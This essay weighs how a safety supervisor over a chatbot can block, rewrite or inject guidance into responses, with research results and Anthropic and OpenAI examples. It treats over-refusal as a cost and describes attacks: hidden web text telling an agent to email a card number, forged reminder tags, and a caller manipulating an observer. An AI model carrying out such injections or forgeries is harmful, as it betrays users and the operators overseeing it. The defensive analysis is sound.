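Blocking a response can do the most harm to people who need a reply. For example, a man might write late at night that he doesn't want to be alive any more. If the supervisor blocks the response because of its subject and the system tells him that it can't help with this request, it has turned him away when he asked for help.

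Blocking the user's message is particularly likely to cause this. Qwen3Guard's policy for messages covers those that raise potentially harmful topics, while its policy for responses covers text that gives the user harmful information or advice. The man's message could trigger an alarm under the first policy, but a kind reply that gives him a crisis line shouldn't trigger one under the second. For self-harm, it is usually better to let the chatbot write a response and then judge it.

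A chatbot's reply may be helpful but incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) covers the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis content "clinically sound", but many conversations that should have led to a referral to professional help didn't. OpenAI disputes that the testing reflects how the safeguards work in practice. If the reviewers are right, blocking those replies would have removed good support. The supervisor could instead have left the replies in place and added the referral underneath.

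A block also removes the useful parts of a response. Someone might ask a health chatbot about a new tablet's side effects, what to eat with it, whether he can drink, and what to do about a missed dose. Suppose only the last answer is wrong. If the supervisor withholds the draft, the user loses the correct answers along with the harmful one. If it cuts off the response mid-stream instead, he keeps whatever came before the bad advice, which is almost nothing if the bad advice comes first. In Li and colleagues' collection, more than half of the sentences in harmful responses were harmless. Many of those were probably useless, like the polite opening of a dangerous answer, so the figure is an upper limit on what a more careful edit could save. A supervisor can also try to repair the draft by rewriting it.

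Finally, the user may try again. If a supervisor detected 90% of harmful requests and each new wording had an independent chance of getting past it, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once about 41% of the time. Rewordings aren't really independent, since a good supervisor will recognise many versions of the same question, but a determined person learns from each refusal. They can also take the question to another chatbot, and then the block doesn't prevent the harm, even though it protects the developer.

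Harmless users also rephrase their requests after a mistaken block. A nurse may get her answer on the second attempt by adding that she is checking a prescription, so a system that punishes every retry would punish her too. Other users will give up. For someone in distress, that can be worse than losing a little time, because the chatbot can no longer help them.

### How people react to different refusals

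The way a chatbot refuses makes a big difference to how people feel about the refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 query-response pairs, varying how the response refused and the motivation behind the query. Partial compliance, which means giving general information without actionable details, worked best. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motivation had a negligible effect.

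The study tested the wording of responses without a second model deciding when to intervene, so it can't show how people react when a response stops halfway or disappears. It also measured how people saw the responses, not whether the partial answers were safe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting intent. That makes sense for keeping users satisfied, but intent may still matter for safety, because a person who means harm may also be happy with a partial answer.

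Chatbots don't seem to use partial compliance by themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models rarely did, and that six reward models, which score responses during training, undervalued it. A developer who wants partial answers will probably have to ask for them.

### What can replace the blocked text

The simplest replacement for a blocked response is a message that gives the reason. The health chatbot could tell the woman that it can't advise on changing a dose, which is more useful than telling her that something went wrong. The supervisor doesn't need to be able to write this message. Qwen3Guard also assigns unsafe text to a category, such as violence, self-harm or personal information, and the system could use the category to choose from messages that people wrote in advance. But if the guard picks the wrong category, the user gets a reason that makes no sense, such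 as a warning about illegal drugs in reply to a question about medication.

A safe partial answer helps her more. It could explain the general rule about missed doses without advising her on this particular tablet. Experts can write such answers in advance for common questions. For other questions, a model has to write them, which costs more and can again produce errors. Some systems re-run the request on another model, which is a form of takeover.

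The third option is to refer the user to help, such as a pharmacist, a crisis line or a poison centre. This is most valuable when the user needs a person rather than information. But people soon learn to skip a helpline number that appears under every refusal, and a novelist who receives one for the tenth time will be irritated. The system can combine all three options for the woman with the tablets by telling her why it stopped, giving her the general rule and suggesting that she ring a pharmacist tonight.

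### OpenAI's interruption messages

OpenAI has built a much sterner replacement response for people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT already refused these requests, but the refusal now comes with interventions that OpenAI says "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, introduced the change.

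According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the message explains the harm of sexualising children, including in AI-generated material, and directs the user to specialist services that help people change their behaviour. It contains no partial answer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI worked out the wording with Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and University of Tasmania researcher Joel Scanlan.

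The system also makes it harder for the user to try again. He can't continue the conversation, and it disappears from his history if he was signed in. OpenAI may also suspend his account. Kumari and The Indian Express say suspensions last 24 hours, but Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, says they happen only in some cases and have no standard length. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a permanent ban and a report to the police.

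The coverage has large gaps. The measures apply to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, and people who aren't signed in may also see the warnings. They don't yet apply to voice mode, the desktop apps, the coding tool Codex, or workspaces for businesses, education and healthcare. Someone who loses access to one account might also open another or switch to a different chatbot.

A mistake here would be far more distressing than an ordinary refusal. A survivor might describe her own abuse, or a parent might ask how to respond to something a child has told him. If the classifier misread either message as a request for abusive material, the user would see a warning aimed at offenders and lose the conversation. OpenAI emails suspended users an explanation and a link to appeal, but an appeal doesn't restore access immediately. Users may also struggle to show what they wrote, because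 the chat is hidden. The company also lists services for people affected by abuse, and it has worked with Anthropic and Google to commission guidance for developers on how to respond when someone discloses abuse.

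## Rewriting a response

The man who asked four questions about his new tablet would lose three good answers if the supervisor blocked the whole response. Rewriting could correct the advice about missed doses and keep the rest. But the user then reads new text from a second model, and that text may contain its own mistakes.

### Three ways to repair a draft

The most thorough method is to have a rewriting model replace the whole draft. A more limited one is to edit only the passages the supervisor has flagged. The supervisor can also send the chatbot a list of faults to fix.

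| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole replacement | Rewriting model reads the conversation and the draft | A complete new response |
| Flagged edits | Rewriting model reads the conversation, the draft and the marked passages | The same draft with those passages changed |
| Fault list | Chatbot reads its own draft and the supervisor's list | A second draft from the chatbot |

Suppose the draft about the blood pressure tablets also tells the woman not to stop taking them suddenly and suggests a daily alarm. A whole replacement would tell her not to take a double dose, but the rewriting model might drop the other advice. A flagged edit would change only the sentence about taking two tablets. With a fault list, the supervisor might point out that the draft approves a double dose without establishing which medicine she takes, and the chatbot would try again.

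The fault list overlaps with guidance injection because the chatbot writes the final text in both, but a fault list points to mistakes in an existing draft, while guidance can also reach the chatbot before it writes anything. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar system for AI agents, which use software tools on a person's behalf. The supervisor sends back feedback on a proposed action, the agent either refuses or proposes a new action, and the supervisor checks the new action too. In one version, the feedback leaves out how severe the problem is, so the agent has to judge whether a revision can make the action safe.

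A system can also combine a list of faults with limited edits. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks governed by long documents full of rules. Small programs check the draft and list the violations. In a second call, the language model receives the draft, up to ten of the violations and an instruction to make minimal local edits. In one task with 14 requirements, the programs found four violations, and correcting only those produced a response that met all 14.

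### From the reply corrector to Aligner

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this idea, a "reply corrector" built at Meta. The corrector took in the conversation, the chatbot's bad reply and the user's complaint about it, such as "That's a quick topic change!", and generated 60 possible corrections. A classifier scored them and kept the best, or skipped the case if it rated all 60 as bad. The researchers used the corrected replies to retrain the chatbot and never showed them to the user.

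A supervisor in a live chat has a harder job because it has to act before the user can complain. When the classifier read only the conversation and the reply, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good replies and on bad ones) was about 75%. This rose to about 95% when it also read the user's next message. The complaint also helped the corrector write better replies.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a corrector that can repair replies as a chatbot produces them. It works with any chatbot, because it needs only the question and the draft. They write it as

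$$\mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_o$ is the original answer, $y_c$ is the corrected answer and $\phi$ stands for the corrector's own parameters. For the training data, people and stronger models revised answers to about 27,000 questions and left acceptable answers as they were. The researchers first trained the corrector to copy answers and then to correct them, so that it would learn not to change everything it read.

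Across 11 chatbots, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9% on two sets of safety questions. The paper's abstract gives a helpfulness gain of 68.9%, which matches the average for two separate tests of empathy and reasoning. These percentages compare the corrected answers with the originals, so they don't show how many harmful answers remained.

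The same corrector made three of the chatbots less helpful on one of the safety sets, by 1.0% to 6.6%. GPT-4 also became less truthful with each of the three sizes of corrector, by 0.2% to 1.2%. These losses are small, but they show that a rewriter can make a response safer but worse in other ways.

Ji and colleagues also compared their corrector with two ways of prompting four chatbots to criticise and revise their own answers. The corrector improved harmlessness more than either method for three of the chatbots, but one method did better for Llama2-13B-Chat (27.4% against 19.5%). The other method, self-critique, made one chatbot 11.6% less harmless, though it improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than the corrector did (26.6% against 17.5%). Giving the chatbot a list of faults found by another model may avoid some of the weakness of self-critique, but the chatbot still has to understand the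 list and act on it.

### Rewriting in current chat systems

Ji and colleagues' corrector needs a finished draft, so it can't work on an answer that is being streamed. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works one sentence at a time, copying sentences that are good enough and rewriting the rest. *CARE* (2025) has the chatbot write an unsafe passage again before the user sees it, like the retry system that Zhao and colleagues tested.

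Neither method can change what the user has already read. For this reason, the guard described in *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, doesn't correct streamed responses, though it can correct complete ones. It checks a streamed response sentence by sentence, and at the first violation it stops the response and sends a refusal.

Other systems reserve rewriting for smaller problems. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university chatbot in which a guard automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones. This is sensible because a draft with a small mistake usually has more worth saving. However, the guard has to judge how severe a problem is as well as detect it.

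The most relevant recent safety test is in *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents JudiAct, a guard trained for chatbots that can read images. In one example, a user asks where the lift is, and the picture shows flames and smoke. Directions to the lift would endanger the user, but a flat refusal would leave them without a way out. JudiAct can send a draft unchanged, have it revised once, or replace it with a fixed request for clarification or a fixed refusal.

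The researchers compared it with guards that could only allow or refuse. The table shows the results when each guard checked finished drafts. An AI judge did most of the scoring.

| Guard | Safety, average of five tests | Safe and helpful answers, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4 (allow or refuse) | 80% | 68% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (allow or refuse) | 90% | 62% |
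| JudiAct (four options) | 86% | 69% |

The strictest guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, made the chatbot safer than JudiAct did, but clearly reduced its helpfulness. Revision may partly explain why JudiAct avoided that loss, but the test doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of requests for clarification or JudiAct's skill at judging drafts. JudiAct also slightly lowered the score on two of the four helpfulness tests. On one of them, XSTest, which tests for exaggerated refusals, the score fell from 85.7% to 84.2%.

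Choosing which drafts to revise is difficult even for people. When two annotators independently chose among the four options, they disagreed in about 14% of cases. More than a third of those disagreements were about whether ordinary help was enough or the case needed a warning or revision. Models need training to identify drafts that need revising. JudiAct had an F1 score of 68% on these drafts, compared with 1% for the model it was built on.

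### Two rewriting results from 2026

*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a rewriter on agents that carry out research or business projects and then report back. After 41 tool calls, an agent might mention "R07" in its reply, a literature index's identifier for a paper the user has never seen. A reply failed if the user couldn't understand it from what they had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it didn't answer the request. Of 480 replies from eight models, 54% failed.

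A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then rewrote the replies at 256 points in these projects. The share of replies that failed fell from 52% to 36%, and the average number of errors and omissions per reply fell from 1.41 to 1.13. An AI model produced these scores, but five human annotators confirmed the main result at 83 points. Without knowing which replies were rewrites, they failed 52% of the originals and 32% of the rewrites.

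The rewriter saw the agent's whole work record, the request, the original reply and a list of what a good reply must contain, so it could look up what "R07" referred to. Even with the record, its rewrites contained about one factual error for every two replies. A supervisor over a health chatbot may have only the conversation, which doesn't show which tablet the woman takes. The test also concerned usability rather than safety, so it gives no estimate of how much harm a rewriter would prevent.

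In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) gave a rewriter a task much closer to the health chatbot's. It received 1,712 medical questions, each with a bad answer, and had to write an accurate and safe replacement for each answer. Its instructions were to keep the format and tone, stay within 25% of the original length, and give substantive advice rather than a referral. On a scale where 100 is the worst advice, the mean score fell from 81.0 to 1.7. Fourteen of the rewrites, or 0.8%, still scored above 50.

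That is a large improvement, but it was measured on training data, not live replies. Epifano wanted to know whether correcting bad examples would stop a model from learning bad behaviour from them. The rewriter didn't have to handle a long conversation or a user trying to manipulate it. The scores also cover only bad answers, so they don't show what happens when a supervisor sends the rewriter a good one by mistake. If a live rewriter did equally well on 10,000 bad drafts, about 80 users would still receive bad advice.

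### New errors from the rewriter

A rewriter can change a sentence's meaning while appearing to change only its wording. For a separate comparison, Epifano had 685 of the bad answers paraphrased, with an instruction to preserve every claim. In one of them, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe". The paraphrases scored about as badly as the originals on average, so this change was found only by a check by hand. *OVERT* (2025), which tests image generators, also found that replacing "pornography" in a user's prompt with a vague euphemism may reduce refusals but changes what the user asked for.

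The rewriter can also omit a warning or a fact. While removing the advice to take two tablets, it might drop the sentence telling the woman not to stop taking them suddenly. The response would then be safe for tonight but lack a warning she needs for the rest of the week. The rewriter that Jiang and colleagues tested left out 0.59 key results per reply, fewer than the 0.68 missing from the originals.

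The rewriter is particularly at risk of inventing facts when it has to sound helpful without enough information. If a developer gave it Epifano's instruction to offer substantive advice rather than a referral, it might tell the woman to leave 12 hours between tablets. That advice sounds careful, but the rewriter doesn't know which tablet she takes. The right answer for her is a referral to a pharmacist.

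Sometimes a rewrite keeps the harm but words it more mildly. The rewriter might produce "two tablets are usually fine, but check with your pharmacist if you're worried". This is more polite than the draft, but she may still take two. Under the health rule that He and colleagues gave their guard, a draft that makes a dosing decision for a particular patient is unacceptable even if it includes a disclaimer or a referral. Removing harm completely can be hard even when a model can locate it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a guard that finds and rewrites the risky words in users' prompts, which made 60.7% of the unsafe prompts safe on average.

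Finally, the chatbot's record of the conversation may no longer match what the user read. A chatbot usually works from a transcript that the software sends it with each new message. If the transcript still contains the original draft, the woman might ask why she shouldn't take two, and the chatbot might reply that two should be fine. A label on the edited reply might explain the contradiction to her, but it wouldn't correct the transcript. Storing the rewrite in place of the draft fixes most of the problem, but it doesn't undo anything else the chatbot did, such as setting a reminder to take two tablets at nine o'clock. Ji and colleagues left conversations with several turns to future work.

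These errors mean that rewriting, unlike blocking, can put bad advice into a response that had none. Suppose a supervisor checks $N$ responses, of which $H$ are harmful. Its sensitivity is $s$ and its false positive rate is $f$. The rewriter repairs a share $r$ of the harmful drafts it receives and puts a harmful mistake into a share $q$ of the harmless ones. The number of harmful responses falls by

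$$srH - fq(N-H).$$

In an invented example, a supervisor checks 100,000 responses, flagging 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A rewriter then repairs 99% of the harmful responses it receives and spoils 1% of the harmless ones. If 100 of the 100,000 responses are harmful, the rewriter repairs about 79 and spoils about 10. If only 10 are harmful, it repairs about 8 and still spoils about 10, so users would be better off without it, at least if the mistakes are equally serious. Blocking the flagged responses instead would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests, but it wouldn't give anyone new false advice.

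### Checking the rewrite

The simplest safeguard is to edit only what the supervisor has flagged. A shorter rewrite has less room for new errors and keeps the user waiting less. At 50 tokens a second, replacing a 40-token passage takes 0.8 seconds, while replacing a 400-token response takes 8 seconds. Ji and colleagues found that they could control how heavily their corrector edited by adjusting its internal activations, which might help a developer keep the changes small.

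Rewriting only the flagged passage leaves any faults elsewhere in the response. The edited passage may also contradict the text around it. If the rewriter removes the advice to take two tablets but leaves "set an alarm so you remember both", the woman will be confused at best.

Limited edits also depend on accurate flags. Qi and colleagues warn that a false flag can lead the model to "fix" a correct draft, so their system makes no edits unless it finds at least two violations. That threshold would be dangerous in a health chatbot, where the only violation may be a single sentence about a double dose. Their system also keeps the original draft if the correction is empty, but this check doesn't catch a non-empty correction that is wrong.

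Giving the rewriter reliable sources, such as the medicine's leaflet and the woman's list of prescriptions, reduces guesswork. The rewriter could then correct the dose from the leaflet instead of from memory. The extra reading takes time and costs money, and a prescription list is private. *Carolina Guide* describes a rule against sending personally identifying information to outside language models. A health service with the same rule would have to remove the woman's details first or run the rewriter on its own computers.

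The system can also check the rewrite before sending it, ideally with a different model from the one that wrote it. This catches some of the rewriter's mistakes but adds another delay. JudiAct took a median of 4.5 seconds per check on a single graphics processor. If the draft and a full rewrite each took 8 seconds, two such checks would bring the total wait to about 25 seconds. A faster guard would shorten the wait, and only flagged responses would need the rewrite and second check.

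If a rewrite fails the check, the system can try again. Repeated attempts do often produce a usable reply. When Jiang and colleagues gave one open-weight model their list of requirements, a single attempt was usable 52% of the time, and at least one of four was usable 84% of the time. But repeated attempts also give bad text more chances to get through. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad rewrites, independently each time. If every attempt is bad, the chance that the checker accepts at least one of $n$ attempts is

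$$1-0.95^n.$$

That is about 14% for three attempts and 95% for 60, the number of candidates Shi and colleagues' corrector wrote. Their classifier picked the best candidate rather than the first acceptable one, but picking the best helps only if some candidates are good.

A developer should therefore set a low limit on attempts and decide what happens when they run out. *CARE* includes such a limit. Shi and colleagues could skip an example their corrector couldn't fix, but a live system has to show the user something. The usual choice would be to block the response and show a prewritten message.

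### When the supervisor should simply answer

To correct the advice about the tablets, a rewriter has to understand the question and know what a safe answer would be, so it could answer the woman directly. Replacing a whole draft also takes at least as much computation as writing a new response of the same length with the same model, because the rewriter has to read the draft first.

Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an answer is easier than writing one, so a small model can do it. Their smallest corrector, with 2 billion parameters, improved GPT-4's harmlessness scores by more than 28%. This is a good argument for having a small model correct a large chatbot's answers. The argument is much weaker when the supervisor is the more capable model, because it could probably write the better answer without the chatbot's draft.

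Jiang and colleagues also tested alternatives to rewriting. In one, they gave the original model the list of requirements just before it replied. In another, the same model wrote the reply in a new conversation, working from the record and the requirements.

| How the reply was written | Failure rate | Errors plus omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 0.52 | 1.41 |
| Original model, with requirements | 0.43 | 1.07 |
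| Original model, new conversation with requirements | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Second model rewrites the original reply | 0.36 | 1.13 |

Rewriting had the lowest failure rate, but giving the original model a single instruction did slightly better on errors and omissions and needed no second model. It is unclear from the table whether the original reply helped the rewriter. The first three rows average eight models that each wrote their own replies, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did all the rewriting, so rewriting's lower failure rate may come from the choice of model.

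Epifano's results are another reason to doubt the value of a bad draft. The medical dataset came with correct answers to the same questions, and these worked about as well as the rewritten answers when used as replacement training data. Each was tested in only three training runs, so they could still differ by a few points. A bad draft can also be worse than no draft. If it addresses only whether two tablets are safe, the rewriter may fail to ask which medicine the woman takes.

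A draft is more valuable when it contains work that would take a lot of effort to repeat, like the agent's 41 tool calls, or when most of it is correct, like the reply to the man with four questions. Little of the draft in the woman's case is worth keeping, so a supervisor that has the right advice for her tonight might as well write the reply itself.

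## Injecting guidance into the chatbot's context

A supervisor can also tell the chatbot what the woman with the blood pressure tablets needs to read and let it write the reply. The supervisor then only has to write a sentence or two, and the reply keeps the voice she is used to. But she is safe only if the chatbot interprets the instruction correctly and follows it.

### How the instruction reaches the chatbot

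The transcript that the software sends to the chatbot normally opens with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. To inject guidance, the supervisor reads the conversation and writes a note, such as an instruction to ask the woman which medicine she takes. The software adds the note to the transcript, and the chatbot writes its reply with the note in view. The user usually sees only the reply. (SHIELD's warnings work differently, because they address the user.)

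A note has more authority in a system message than in a user message. Anthropic's developer guide *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, the developer who runs the app. When the two conflict, the system message takes precedence. Claude should therefore still follow a note in a system message if the woman replies that she doesn't want questions, just a yes or no. Later system messages also override earlier ones, so the note can suspend one of the app's own rules, such as an instruction to keep every answer to one line.

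The supervisor could edit the system prompt instead, but this takes a lot of computation in a long conversation. The service can reuse its earlier processing only up to the first change in the text, and the system prompt comes near the beginning, so the model would have to reprocess most of the conversation. If the supervisor adds a note at the end, the model only has to process the note and whatever follows it.

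By default, the note stays in the transcript for the rest of the conversation. In September 2026, Anthropic began testing system messages that last for one turn, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Once the user writes again, Claude no longer receives the note. This would keep a warning about tonight's tablets out of a later discussion of her holiday, but the supervisor would have to send it again if she brought up the tablets again.

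### Guidance before the reply or a turn later

If the chatbot waits for the supervisor before it starts writing, the guidance can shape the current reply, but every user has to wait for the check. The supervisor can instead read a finished draft and have the chatbot start again. Its guidance can then address specific mistakes in the draft, but the wait is much longer.

A parallel observer avoids the wait by letting the chatbot answer while the supervisor is still checking the conversation. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* describes one for a ride-share company's telephone support line. A fast model, GPT-4.1-mini, talks with the caller. Each time the caller speaks, the more capable GPT-4.1 checks the caller's last ten turns for five problems, including threats, attempted fraud and immediate physical danger. If it finds one, the software adds a prewritten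 instruction to the fast model's context, which takes effect on that model's next turn.

The table compares the timings for a check that takes one second and a reply that takes eight. (These figures are invented, and they leave out any check of the second draft.)

| When the supervisor reads | Time to the complete reply | First reply it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot writes | 9 seconds | The current one |
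| After a finished draft | 9 seconds, or 17 with a new draft | The current one |
| While the chatbot answers | 8 seconds | The next one |

A parallel observer's guidance would arrive too late for the woman with the tablets, because the chatbot could correct itself only if she wrote again. Parallel observers suit harms that build up slowly. If a companion chatbot has spent thirty messages encouraging a user to drop his friends, it makes little difference whether the guidance arrives at message 31 or 32. But if a caller is in physical danger, even a one-turn delay could be serious if the agent spends that turn asking for a booking number.

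LiveKit's observer also reads only the caller's side of the conversation, on the grounds that the agent's replies don't need policy monitoring. That may be reasonable when the main worry is how callers behave, but in a health chatbot such an observer would miss dangerous answers to ordinary questions.

The chatbot can also ask for guidance itself. In August 2026 Anthropic added an "advisor" to its service for running AI agents. The advisor is a model at least as capable as the agent's own, and the agent can consult it partway through a turn. This saves paying for a strong supervisor on every message, but the agent has to realise that it needs help, so a chatbot that confidently approves a double dose probably wouldn't ask.

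### Anthropic's reminders to Claude

Anthropic injects guidance in its own chat app. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 5 in November 2026 (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026), Anthropic tells Claude that it may receive reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The six messages include "cyber_warning", "ethics_reminder" and "long_conversation_reminder". Anthropic adds "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions in a long chat. Claude should follow this reminder when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

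The prompt doesn't include the wording of the reminders or the length at which a conversation counts as long. Unofficial, less reliable accounts fill in some of these details. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports that the long-conversation reminder repeats instructions about the user's wellbeing once the chat passes a certain number of tokens. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post about relationships with AI, claims that a classifier can also trigger the reminder.

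Some users have disliked the results. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem*, an opinion piece, describes conversations that go well until the reminder appears in Claude's visible reasoning, after which Claude becomes critical. One user complained that every long conversation eventually turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. These accounts come from people annoyed enough to complain, so they can't show how often this happens or how many people the reminder helped. Someone who is losing touch with reality may well see an honest reply as hostile. But because users saw the reminder in Claude's reasoning just before the change, it is a more likely cause than the length of the chat alone.

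Another complaint is that Claude tells people to go to bed at the wrong time of day, but the evidence that injected guidance causes this is weaker. Noqta reports cases as early as 8:30 a.m. and blames the wellbeing section of the system prompt together with the long-conversation reminder. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. His description would fit a habit from training just as well.

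The reminders seem to have changed little during 2026. The April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists the same six and also puts the long-conversation reminder at the end of the user's message. The November prompt does have a new instruction for when Claude becomes worried about someone's mental health. Claude should raise the concern kindly, without recounting the conversation or auditing its own earlier behaviour. This might prevent some of the abrupt changes that users described, where Claude turns against ideas it was helping with minutes earlier. The complaints had continued into 2026, when Codependent AI reported that many people were getting the reminders "all over again".

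### How the chatbot can mishandle a note

When the software appends a note to the user's message, the chatbot may mistake it for something the user wrote. A user enjoying a long discussion of philosophy might find Claude responding to worries about his mental health that he never expressed.

Users can also forge a note by ending a message with tagged text that claims to come from Anthropic. In the system prompt, Anthropic sensibly tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions, so a forged one can't give it permission to do anything dangerous. Anthropic also asks Claude to be cautious about tagged text in the user's message. In April this applied to text that encouraged Claude to act against its values, and by November it applied to tagged text in general. A more suspicious chatbot may also start to ignore real reminders.

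A system message largely avoids both problems, because an app's users normally can't write one. But the chatbot may still ignore it. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can ignore a system message placed directly after the output of a tool, such as a web search. It trains them to distrust instructions that arrive through tools, and they can treat the system message as part of that untrusted text. Claude also resists instructions that appear to work against the user, so Anthropic recommends stating what has changed rather than ordering Claude to ignore what the user said. "Nobody has established which medicine this is" should therefore work better than "Don't do what she asks."

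The supervisor can create a security problem by copying the user's words into the note. Anthropic advises developers to keep text from outside the conversation out of system messages, because Claude would follow it as an instruction from the operator. A supervisor's summary carries the same risk. LiveKit's observer adds a short analysis of the call to each prewritten instruction. If a caller could get the observer to write "this customer has been verified and is owed a refund", the agent would treat the caller's claim as company policy. Leaving out the analysis would prevent this, but the agent would have less information about what was wrong.

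A chatbot can also apply a note too widely. The section on over-the-counter medicines for children in the Opus 5 prompt shows how a developer can limit this. It applies only when the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child, and it excludes healthcare professionals asking for work. Claude then asks for the child's age and weight if it has neither, and reports the dose on the product's label instead of giving a number from memory. If a supervisor injected the same rule whenever someone mentioned a dose, Claude might ask for a child's age when an adult wanted to know about his own medicine.

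Even a carefully chosen instruction can have side effects that the developer doesn't notice. In April 2026 Anthropic withdrew a change to the prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, because in combination with other prompt changes it made the code Claude Code wrote worse. Users had been reporting problems since early March, some of which had other causes, and at first Anthropic couldn't reproduce them in its tests or its own use of the tool. A supervisor's note reaches far fewer conversations than that change, which applied to every user, so its side effects would be even harder to find.

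Finally, the chatbot may repeat the note to the user. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 included a sample request for a birthday banner and a sample reply. When he sent Claude the same request, it answered in almost the same words as the sample and drew the same skateboarding axolotl. A close match isn't surprising when the request is identical, but a supervisor should assume that the user may see anything in its note. If the note to the health chatbot said "possible overdose attempt", a woman who had simply forgotten a tablet could end up reading it.

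### Feedback compared with blocking

Researchers have studied guidance mainly in AI agents, where the supervisor judges a proposed action rather than a reply. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guard that checks each use of a tool, and a method by which the agent reasons again with the guard's feedback. In slightly simplified notation, the guard models

$$P(y_t, v_t, h_t, r_t \mid a_t, H_t, u)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent proposes at step $t$, $H_t$ is the history so far and $u$ is the user's request. The guard writes a short piece of reasoning, $r_t$, before it gives three judgements. These are whether the request is harmful ($h_t$), whether the action is linked to an attack by a third party ($v_t$), and how safe the action is ($y_t$).

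The agent can use the separate judgements to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent is booking a hotel and reads a web page with hidden text telling it to email the user's card number to a stranger. If the guard halts the agent, the user is safe but the hotel isn't booked. If the guard reports that the email comes from an attack and the user's request is harmless, the agent can drop the email and finish the booking. Feedback is much less useful when the user's own request is harmful, because there may be no safe version of the task to complete.

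As with the hotel booking, the woman's request is harmless and only the draft is dangerous. But many existing controls can't send feedback to the chatbot. For example, Anthropic's "inference hooks" for business customers, which it began testing in August 2026, hold each prompt until the customer's security server allows or denies it.

Results from agents suggest that supervision doesn't have to make a system less useful. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, Lin and colleagues' supervisor cut token use by about 30% while the success rate stayed at 50.9%. Success rose from 19% to 27% on the hardest tasks but fell from 53% to 51% on those of medium difficulty. The supervisor looked for errors and wasted effort, so this was not a test of safety, and guidance was only one of its actions.

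Jiang and colleagues tested something closer to guidance on its own when they gave their agents a list of requirements just before each reply, but most of the failures remained. If a chatbot followed safety notes no better than that, guidance would prevent far less harm than blocking.

How much less depends on how often the chatbot follows a note well enough to make its reply safe. The table uses invented figures for 100,000 replies, of which 100 would be harmful. The supervisor flags 80% of the harmful replies and 1% of the harmless ones. The chatbot follows 70% of the notes in harmful cases, and an unnecessary note makes a harmless reply noticeably worse 10% of the time. In the last row, a second check stops 80% of the replies that are still harmful and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones.

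| Action | Harmful replies prevented | Harmless requests refused | Harmless replies made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 80 | About 1,000 | None |
| Guidance | 56 | None | About 100 |
| Guidance, then a second check | 75 | About 100 | About 90 |

With guidance alone, 24 more people receive a harmful reply than with blocking, but about 1,000 fewer people are refused. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It may be for clumsy diet advice, but it clearly isn't for instructions on making a weapon. The second check restores most of the protection with about a tenth of the refusals, though redrafting and checking take time.

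### When a false alarm stops being cheap

A mistaken note usually does the user little harm because the chatbot still answers and can judge whether the note applies. The chatbot might ask the man whose doctor doubled his dose yesterday whether the new instructions came from his prescriber, then give him the same advice it would have given without the note. If the supervisor had blocked the reply, he would have received no advice.

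This advantage shrinks if the note stays in the conversation. Suppose the supervisor wrongly adds one after 0.5% of harmless messages, independently each time. In a conversation with 100 messages, notes that last one turn will affect half a reply on average. If every note stays for good, the expected number of replies written under at least one mistaken note is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.995^{t}\right)\approx 22.$$

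Some instructions need to apply for the rest of the conversation. Under the Opus 5 prompt, for example, Claude should give no precise figures about food or exercise once a person shows signs of disordered eating. This protects someone who might otherwise get the figures by asking again later. But if a supervisor injected this rule after mistaking a diabetic's carbohydrate counting for an eating disorder, the diabetic would lose access to figures he needs until he started a new chat.

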